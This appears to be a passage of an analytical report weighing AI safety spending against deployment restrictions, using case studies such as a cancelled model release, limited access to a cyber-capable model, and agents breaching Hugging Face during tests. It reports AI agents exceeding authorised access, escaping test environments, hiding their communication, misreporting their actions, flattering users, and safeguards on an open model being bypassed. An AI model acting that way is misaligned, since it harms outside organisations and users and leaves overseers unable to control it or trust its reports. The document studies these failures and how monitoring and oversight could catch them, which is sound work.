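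A company can at least use the figures to work out how much the spending would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. If each engineer's former work was worth $1 million a year, moving 100 of them would cost $100 million a year. That would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point, or of a $100 billion loss by a tenth of a point. These numbers are invented, and it is hard to judge whether the engineers would lower the probability by that much. But a company could ask each team to defend such an estimate before moving anyone.

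OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models of a certain capability use tools. If the company judged the risks correctly, the extension probably averted less harm per unit of computing power than the original monitoring. The overall figure of 20% does not separate the two, so even a good estimate of total harm averted would give only the average harm averted per unit of computing power.

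The companies also define safety work differently. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power that OpenAI used for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. Those runs could reasonably count as either safety work or model development. Anthropic's count includes security staff, but some security spending would make sense even for a company that cared only about profit. Mathur reports, for example, that Anthropic plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

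Published figures barely include the cost of restrictions. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Neither gave an amount. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. The wait could be costly, but it would not show up in a count of safety staff. Anyone relying on published figures would therefore overestimate internal process's share of the total cost of safety.

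Companies have their own reasons to publish such figures. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and rivals then copy those practices to compete for staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join. If this works, spending at one company can reduce risk at others, a benefit that would not appear in the first company's accounts. But it also gives companies a reason to favour safety measures that impress recruits, and a large safety staff is easier to advertise than a decision not to sell a product.

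### An assessment of twelve safety frameworks

Outside assessors can check whether a company's written procedures contain the parts that other dangerous industries rely on. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, did this for twelve companies in December 2025, scoring each framework on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

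Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other. Nearly all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds at which development would pause, and a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal audit. Internal auditors are employees who check whether other teams follow the company's procedures and whether those procedures work. They normally report to the board, not to the managers they examine. Without them, senior managers may have to rely on teams' own reports about their work, as hospitals did with surgical checklists.

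The scores rate documents, so they can overstate or understate what a company does. A company might have good auditors and not mention them, or promise audits that never happen. A score of 35% doesn't mean that a framework removes 35% of the risk. The criteria come from established practice in other industries, and nobody has shown that AI companies with higher scores cause less harm. Some frameworks have also changed since the assessment.

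The missing risk limits still make it hard to compare safety measures. A company that has never decided how much risk it accepts cannot tell whether another review is enough or whether it should restrict the system. A written limit might be wrong, but it would let the board see what the managers had assumed.

Adding every missing practice could be wasteful. A company that responded to a low score by writing 40 new procedures might produce the safety clutter described earlier. An internal audit team that could recommend removing useless checks would be a better start, since it could improve the procedures the company already pays for.

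### What experts expect to work

Where measurements are missing, researchers have surveyed experts. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 mitigation measures drawn from earlier research. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

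More than 60% of the experts surveyed agreed that each of three measures was effective in all four risk areas: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before deployment, and assessing risks before deployment. Each measure also appeared in more than 40% of the combinations that experts preferred.

All three measures produce information, so their value depends on whether the company acts on it. The experts may have assumed that it would. An expert could rate the same audit as effective or useless depending on that assumption.

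The survey also collected opinions on effectiveness without establishing how much risk each measure reduces per dollar. A measure that most experts consider effective may reduce less risk for the money than a cheap, effective one that only a few have heard of. Experts can't easily correct their mistakes, either. Unlike a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether it rained, someone who recommends an audit to prevent a catastrophe may never find out whether it helped.

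Trials have contradicted expert expectations about lockable pesticide boxes and about how much language models would help novices in a laboratory. It is still reasonable to use expert opinion to choose which measures to test first, but that opinion is a poor reason to stop testing them.

The survey is also from 2024, when most discussion of audits was about the period before public release. A respondent today would know that models can cause serious damage during training and internal tests, and might give more weight to containment and to limits on internal use.

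### Reviews at Microsoft and Meta

Large technology companies also review many products that are far from the frontier. Microsoft requires staff to report "sensitive uses" of AI, such as systems that could affect someone's legal position or access to a job, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A central team advises on the project and can set extra requirements. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), staff had made more than 900 submissions since 2019, including about 300 in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases concerned generative AI.

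These counts show that staff use the programme and that demand has grown, but not how often a review changed anything. The most useful additional figures would be how many projects Microsoft refused, restricted or altered, and how many serious problems later appeared in projects it had approved. A low refusal rate would still be ambiguous, because teams that expect a refusal may never submit their projects.

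Meta has looked for savings in a larger set of reviews. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision listing the risks and launch requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements.

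Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees worried that products would launch faster with less scrutiny.

Whether automation frees experts for hard cases or removes scrutiny depends mainly on how well it sorts the cases. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes a year, 20 of which have a serious defect, and its experts have 2,000 hours to review them. If they spend two hours on each change, they catch 40% of the defects, or 8. If software clears 900 changes and sends the experts the other 100, they can spend 20 hours on each and catch 80% of the defects they see. They then catch 12 defects if the software sends them 15 of the 20 defective changes, but only 5 or 6 if it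 sends them 7, which is fewer than they would catch without the software.

In this example, automation helps if the software sends more than half of the defective changes to experts. A company could estimate that share by having experts fully review a random sample of the changes the software clears. The sample would need to be fairly large, because serious defects should be rare among cleared changes. The calculation assumes that the company keeps all its reviewers. If it uses the software to cut their hours by 90%, the experts have only two hours for each hard case, and automation can only reduce the number of defects they catch.

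Another weakness of questionnaires is that product teams want to launch and can learn which answers avoid a human review. Taking some answers directly from the product's code and data would make avoiding review this way harder.

Human review is a weak standard for comparison, though. In the mammography experiment, even experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions, and an employee with hundreds of routine forms to approve may hardly read them. Software applies the same test to the last form as to the first, but it also repeats its mistakes, so a single gap can let through a whole class of dangerous products.

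Frontier developers are moving in the same direction. At OpenAI, automated investigators already examine most of what the detectors flag before people see it, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Automation may be the only affordable way to monitor so many agents. But if a monitor tends to miss the same problems as the model it watches, it could miss the failures that matter most. Some human checks on random samples would therefore be worth paying for, even if they rarely found anything.

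### What compliance costs in Europe

Smaller organisations rarely publish safety budgets, but economists have estimated what the European Union's AI Act would cost them. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues put the yearly cost of compliance at about €29,000 for a high-risk AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. A company without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

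Opponents and supporters of the law drew very different conclusions from these numbers. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021) replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. A medical device maker that already tests its products and keeps records would have much lower additional costs.

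Both sides estimated the cost of a draft law before chatbots became widespread, so the totals are out of date. The distinction between total and additional cost still applies to any safety budget. If a bank would have tested its credit-scoring system anyway, the law caused neither the expense nor the resulting reduction in risk.

The fixed costs also weigh more heavily on companies with fewer high-risk products. At the upper estimate, a quality management system costs €330,000 for a company with one such product and €33,000 per product for a company with ten. A small company may respond by not offering its high-risk product. The rule about internal process is then in effect a deployment restriction, based on the company's size rather than the product's danger.

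## What happened when AI deployments were restricted

Developers and governments have restricted AI systems often enough to show what such decisions involve. Nobody has counted the harm these restrictions prevented, though researchers did so for Sri Lanka's pesticide bans. An organisation can cancel or delay a release, limit who may use the system or what they may do with it, or withdraw it after release.

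| Decision | Case | What somebody measured | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deceptive behaviour than an earlier model in internal tests | Harm the release would have caused |
| Delay | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Skill at weapons-related tasks | Whether the tests were worth the wait |
| Limit access | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Over 10,000 software flaws found by defenders | Attacks prevented |
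| Limit use | Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | No known measure of harm | Effect on teenagers |
| Withdraw | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No known measure of harm | Whether foreign access was dangerous |

### Cancelling and delaying a release

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but dropped the release after internal safety tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It persisted with hard tasks better than earlier models, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

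NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model, but they didn't measure the losses this would have caused. The harm averted also depends on what customers used instead. Many presumably stayed with GPT-6 Astra, which in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain. For those customers, the cancellation averted only the difference in harm between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra.

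The cost of the cancellation is unknown, but OpenAI didn't lose everything it had spent on the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to train the same base model further for later versions, and that Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the cancellation became public. OpenAI has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cancellation may have worked much like a delay.

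Anthropic's delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much shorter. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February 2025, senior members of the company's safety team warned Amodei that the model could help people make biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. The release was days away. Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, according to Infobae, which relayed the rest of Bloomberg's account. He ordered further tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic then released it.

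Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the company's review of the model. Anthropic tested six versions and gave the decision-makers the highest scores any version reached. One team measured dangerous capabilities and another criticised its report. The two teams went through several extra rounds because the first results were hard to interpret.

They concluded that the model could stay at ASL-2, the company's level for models that cannot reliably give weapons advice beyond what a web search would find. But some trials had shown that the model helped people with related tasks, so Anthropic sped up its work on filters and monitoring. It also warned that its next model might need stricter safeguards. The next major model, Claude Opus 4, launched with them, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

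A rough calculation suggests that the delay was cheap, although Amodei called it "painful". Infobae reports that in April Anthropic projected annual revenue of $2 billion, twice as much as four months earlier. A week's revenue in February was therefore between about $20 million and $40 million. Unless customers left for good, the company probably lost much less than that, because its older models stayed on sale. Even at $40 million, a 1% chance of preventing a $4 billion loss would have justified the wait. The 1% is hypothetical, but a successful biological attack could easily cost more than $4 billion.

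### Limiting access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release, according to The Next Web. Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them without human help. The Los Angeles Times' *Wipe out a 'civilization'?* (2026) reports that the model found a 17-year-old flaw in a widely used operating system and used it to take control of servers. A month before the announcement, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had told colleagues he didn't think they should release Mythos yet, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*.

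Anthropic instead gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own researchers, reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the most concrete result in the five cases, but it mostly measures the model's skill. Defenders could also have found these flaws after a public release, but the restriction let them start before attackers had the same tool.

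The count also doesn't show how many flaws were serious, how many the owners fixed, or how many somebody would have found anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many such bugs without models like Mythos.

OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they use its models with the strongest exploitation skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Limiting only the dangerous features costs less than withholding a whole model, since ordinary customers can still use it for writing or accounting. But the success of this deployment decision depends on how well the developer's internal process recognises dangerous requests and checks who is making them.

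### Limiting uses and withdrawing a system

In October 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Families had sued the company over harm to their children, including suicides, and regulators had raised questions. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with the characters.

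The company said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, so it probably lost only a modest part of its business. The 10% figure is uncertain because it relied on the ages users gave. The restriction's effect also depends on the age checks, since a teenager who passes as an adult keeps access. Teenagers who lose access can move to a general-purpose chatbot. Others may spend the time with friends, or lose something that had comforted them. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers before and after the change and record what they used instead.

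Government action prompted the clearest withdrawal. In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safety measures. Within days, the US administration banned foreign governments, companies and individuals from using either model, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone to comply, according to Hindustan Times. American customers lost the models too, including any who were using them to find flaws in their own software. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has since released updates to both lines.

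Nobody has published an estimate of the harm this averted. The case shows that a developer can withdraw a model quickly while it controls access, though a narrow order may have much wider effects if the company cannot separate the customers it covers from the rest. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies already in use, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

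### How long one developer's restriction can last

A restriction on dangerous capabilities loses most of its effect once people can get those capabilities elsewhere. Open-weight models are the most important alternative source because their developers can't monitor use or ban users.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | About 4 months |
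| AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models and the frontier, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, later in 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed-model frontier, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese and US models in general | 6 to 12 months |

The last two figures come from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from Amodei's essay, as reported by Mathur. Amodei's figure is an executive's judgement and covers all Chinese models, while the others rest on test scores. The estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show a trend.

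AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how it arrived at its range. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a model released almost seven months earlier.

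AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how an attack on a well-protected company would go. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it didn't tune its set-up to get their best performance.

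The past lag between closed and open models may not predict the next one. In April 2026, AISI observed unusually large jumps in cyber capability from both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its results did not show whether open models would match them as quickly.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights about two weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could be due to chance.

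Barry's figure implies a longer window. If his lag runs back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the frontier models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may have caught up at writing exploits but not across all cyber skills. The Chrome test is more relevant for an attacker who only needs an exploit.

A restriction works at most until open models catch up, and another closed developer may offer the capability sooner. Amodei estimates that leading US companies are often only a few months apart. By 23 June, according to Axios, OpenAI had made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive, and the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. After that, Anthropic's restriction could protect people only to the extent that OpenAI kept its own model away from attackers.

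Theft of a model's weights could end the restriction at any time. But limited access might prolong it a little by making it harder for competitors to train their own models on the restricted model's outputs.

### Displacement and the head start

Displacement is harder to estimate than the lag because it depends on who moves and where they go. If an honest customer switches to another supplier, the main effect is that the first developer loses revenue. But an attacker who switches to an open model escapes the monitoring and account bans that might have stopped them, so some displaced use could be more dangerous than it was before the switch.

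Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model, in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells Claude, a closed rival, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

When a capability spreads to open models, more attackers may also be able to afford it. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

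A temporary restriction can have a lasting effect if defenders use the time to search their own software with the restricted model, fix what they find and install the updates. They can also replace equipment that no longer gets updates and tighten basic protections such as passwords and backups. Some of this work is slow. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports a flaw in EDK II, the low-level software that starts many servers, and fixes may take months. Google found the same flaw, which suggests that attackers with similar tools could too.

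An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the head start matters. Suppose releasing a model to everyone would cause $20 million of harm a month, and a restriction prevents three quarters of it until an equivalent open model appears. The restriction also costs $12 million a month in lost benefits. Defenders need two months to prepare fixes. In each later month of the restriction, they remove a tenth of the threat remaining at the start, on top of what they would have removed if attackers had got the model at the same time. These extra fixes keep their value for a year after the restriction ends.

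| Months the restriction lasts | Harm averted during it ($m) | Harm averted afterwards ($m) | Benefits lost ($m) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 24 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 45 | 24 | 36 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 60 | 48 | 48 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 75 | 72 | 60 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 105 | 120 | 84 | 2.68 |

Without the fixes, the yield would be 1.25 however long the restriction lasted, because the harm averted and the benefits lost both grow in proportion to time. With the fixes, a longer restriction is worth more per month. At four months, the low end of AISI's range, the fixes account for almost half of the harm averted. A two-month restriction ends before defenders have fixed anything.

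The result can reverse if harmful use moves to other suppliers. If three quarters of it moved immediately, the restriction would directly avert only $5 million of harm a month, less than the $12 million it costs. The head start would also shrink, because most attackers would already have a comparable tool. A developer should therefore check what its rivals offer before restricting a model, and check again every few weeks.

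The best evidence on how much harm Anthropic's restriction prevented might come from what happened after GLM-5.3's weights became public. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month later, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It also hints that releasing Mythos Preview in April might have done less harm than Anthropic feared.

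This is weak evidence, however, because attackers rarely disclose their tools and victims may take months to notice a break-in. Few attacks could also mean that Project Glasswing's head start worked, by removing flaws that GLM-5.3 would otherwise have exploited, rather than that the danger was exaggerated. To find out, someone would have to test whether GLM-5.3 can still exploit the flaws that defenders found, using systems in real use, and compare the results for patched and unpatched systems.

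### A rule that makes discontinuation the default

Public bodies mostly buy or adapt AI, so their main choice is whether to keep using a system. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices.

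M-25-21 ties internal process to a deployment decision more firmly than most company frameworks do. If a system fails a review and managers do nothing, they are supposed to lose the system, so an agency that values it has a strong reason to pay for the tests.

Agencies have ways to avoid discontinuing a system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Some waivers will be sensible. If an agency uses AI to route emergency calls, for example, switching it off because an assessment is late could be more dangerous than leaving it on. An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a system isn't high-impact, and staff who want to keep the system have a reason to argue for that.

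Agencies' published AI inventories therefore don't reliably show how much risk the rule has removed. A system listed as retired may have failed the minimum practices, but the agency may also have replaced the software or let a contract lapse. A small number of waivers could mean that agencies follow the practices, or that they classify few systems as high-impact. To measure the rule's effect, agencies would need to record why each use ended, what staff did instead, and how many errors occurred under the old and new methods. Without those records, the claim that mandatory discontinuation reduces harm is based on the incentives it creates rather than on observed results.

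### The case against restriction

The most direct objection to restrictions is that they deprive people of useful systems, including people who would use them for safety. In June 2026, three months after advising against releasing Mythos, Carlini was part of a team trying to convince the White House that the world would be better off with Fable 5 available. These positions are compatible because Fable 5 had safety measures meant to limit dangerous uses. Testers can partly measure whether those measures were good enough by counting how often they get past them, but how much remaining risk to accept in return for the benefits is a judgement.

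Carlini's change of position suggests that developers should say in advance what would end a restriction, such as a filter that passes a specified test or a date by which major software suppliers have installed fixes. Otherwise, a restriction could outlast the danger, or end as soon as it becomes commercially awkward.

A second objection is that rivals will fill the gap. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a version of this argument to explain why the company had weakened its safety policy earlier in 2026. According to The Next Web, he said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei argues for slowing AI development but considers stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.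 Both men are predicting how rivals would behave, and their company gains from continuing development.

The measured lags support part of the objection, since no single developer can keep a cyber capability scarce for long. But a few months can be enough to fix important flaws, and rivals sometimes restrict their models too. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it ran safety checks with vetted partners. KrASIA reports that Z.ai initially planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. Once the weights were public, anyone could run and modify the model, so Z.ai's restriction gave defenders very little time.

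The availability of rival models also matters less when the danger comes from a model's own behaviour. If OpenAI cancels a model that exceeds its authority and every customer moves to a rival's model that asks permission, the cancellation has still reduced the risk. Rival models matter more when an attacker wants a particular capability, because the attacker can get it from any supplier that offers it.

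AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large jumps in cyber capability, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic's warning was only marketing. Infobae reports that some sceptics suspect AI companies of emphasising risks to make their products seem more powerful, and calling a model "too powerful to release" is good publicity. Outside testing like AISI's is the best answer to that suspicion, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was right to keep its model from the public.

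Restricting a model's release also does not prevent harm before release. The model in OpenAI's 20 September incident was still in training and, according to Mint, was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so cancelling the October release could not have prevented the incident. Training the cancelled model's base further also carries risks.

Developers can also apply deployment restrictions to their own staff. Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Amodei called the delays in launching models internally and commercially "costly", according to Scripps News.

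## Case reports: which failures each kind of spending could have stopped

Four well-documented failures show what a different deployment decision or a better internal process might have prevented. Two happened while AI developers were testing their models, one followed a routine update to ChatGPT, and one was an Australian government scheme that used automation to raise unlawful debts. In each case it is fairly clear when the harm began and what the organisation already knew. What would have prevented the harm is a matter of judgement, and people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how easily someone could have changed it.

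### Two failures during testing

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. While trying to complete these tests, the models also gained unauthorised access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that only a few employees used and the company never intended to release.

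OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it let the test environment connect to a shared internal service. These were the deployment decisions that mattered, and different choices could probably have prevented the breach.

The company had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
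|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders in charge of incident response still didn't grasp the significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken control of the shared service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
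| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert came two weeks before the breach. Better detection alone would not have been enough by then, because staff had found the problem and decided the test could continue.

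The effect of stopping the test on 27 June is less certain. Other test runs carried out the breach two weeks later, so ending one run would have helped only if OpenAI had also suspended the rest until it understood what the agents were doing. After the July alert, OpenAI suspended its cyber tests for only about two days. It fixed the weaknesses it had found, but a day after the restart the agents got back on the internet through another that it had missed.

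After the breach, OpenAI removed the shared service from the test environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Doing this before restarting the tests on 7 July would have protected it against unknown weaknesses as well as known ones. That would probably have prevented the breach, although agents this persistent might have found another route. It would also have delayed any work that needed outside software or web access. But investigating the attack probably cost millions of dollars in computing power alone, so even a fairly expensive delay could have been worth it.

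OpenAI could also have changed the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been correctly solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Dropping them would have removed much of the agents' reason to look for answers elsewhere. But developers need unsolved tasks to notice when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't. Limiting how long a model may keep trying would preserve more of the test's value, and OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident had used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning.

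The gap in internal process is easier to identify. OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It had a good reason to switch off filters that refuse dangerous requests, because they would have lowered the scores. A monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered them, and the main expense of extending it to the riskiest tests would have been computing power.

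OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, the earliest from April. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

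Anthropic traced the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic had therefore already made a deployment decision that would have prevented the harm, but nobody had checked that it was in force. Such a restriction does little unless some internal process verifies it.

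The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, so staff who read a random 1% of the records would have had about a 6% chance of seeing even one of the six. Checking each environment's connections before using it would probably have revealed the fault behind all three incidents at much lower cost. Anthropic lists this check and live monitoring of the tests among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems the test covered.

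Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The company stands to benefit from that interpretation, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account on 30 July.

Both companies' accounts imply that a model can be more dangerous during testing than after public release. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the ChatGPT set-up. If these claims are right, a developer that spends its whole safety budget on the public product is spending it where the risk is lower.

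### A replay and a live alarm

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its expanded monitoring system to test whether better monitoring would have caught it. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026), the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI had claimed that an earlier version would have given more than a day's warning.

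The replay was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. For its investigation in August, it had tuned its monitor to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the later system kept that tuning, the replay is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of failure. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) adds that nobody has published an independent validation. Press accounts of the replay also don't give the number of false alarms the same settings would raise in ordinary work. If the system paged staff 50 times a day, they might have ignored the right alert.

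On 20 September 2026, a model in training reached the internet, and the monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, so staff could investigate while the training run was still under way, as Business Today notes. This alarm is better evidence that the monitoring works, because OpenAI could not have tuned the system to the event in advance.

However, one success doesn't establish a high detection rate. A monitor that catches one escape in five would have had a 20% chance of catching this one. If it had missed the escape, OpenAI might have had nothing to report, so the public is more likely to hear about the monitor's successes than its failures.

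OpenAI can look for some of those failures. Diario TI reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity its first detectors pass as harmless to a second automated reviewer. If the second reviewer found two serious cases in that sample in a month, OpenAI could estimate that the first detectors had missed about 40. The estimate would leave out anything the second reviewer also missed, but would still be more informative than another replay of July.

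If the replay's 30-hour margin is right, even the two and a half hours that passed before the work stopped in September would have been fast enough in July. But the margin would not have helped if responders had let the test continue, as on-call staff did on 27 June. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules need little computing power but will probably cause some unnecessary stops.

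### A warning that did not change the decision

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows a different way to waste a warning. OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April. It made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The harm began with external deployment, which exposed a large audience to the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

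OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none had specifically named sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of trial users liked the new version. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers.

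The user trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judges its trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had trained the update partly on the same ratings. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a measure of how pleased they are, so a trial with ten times as many users would only have measured their approval more precisely.

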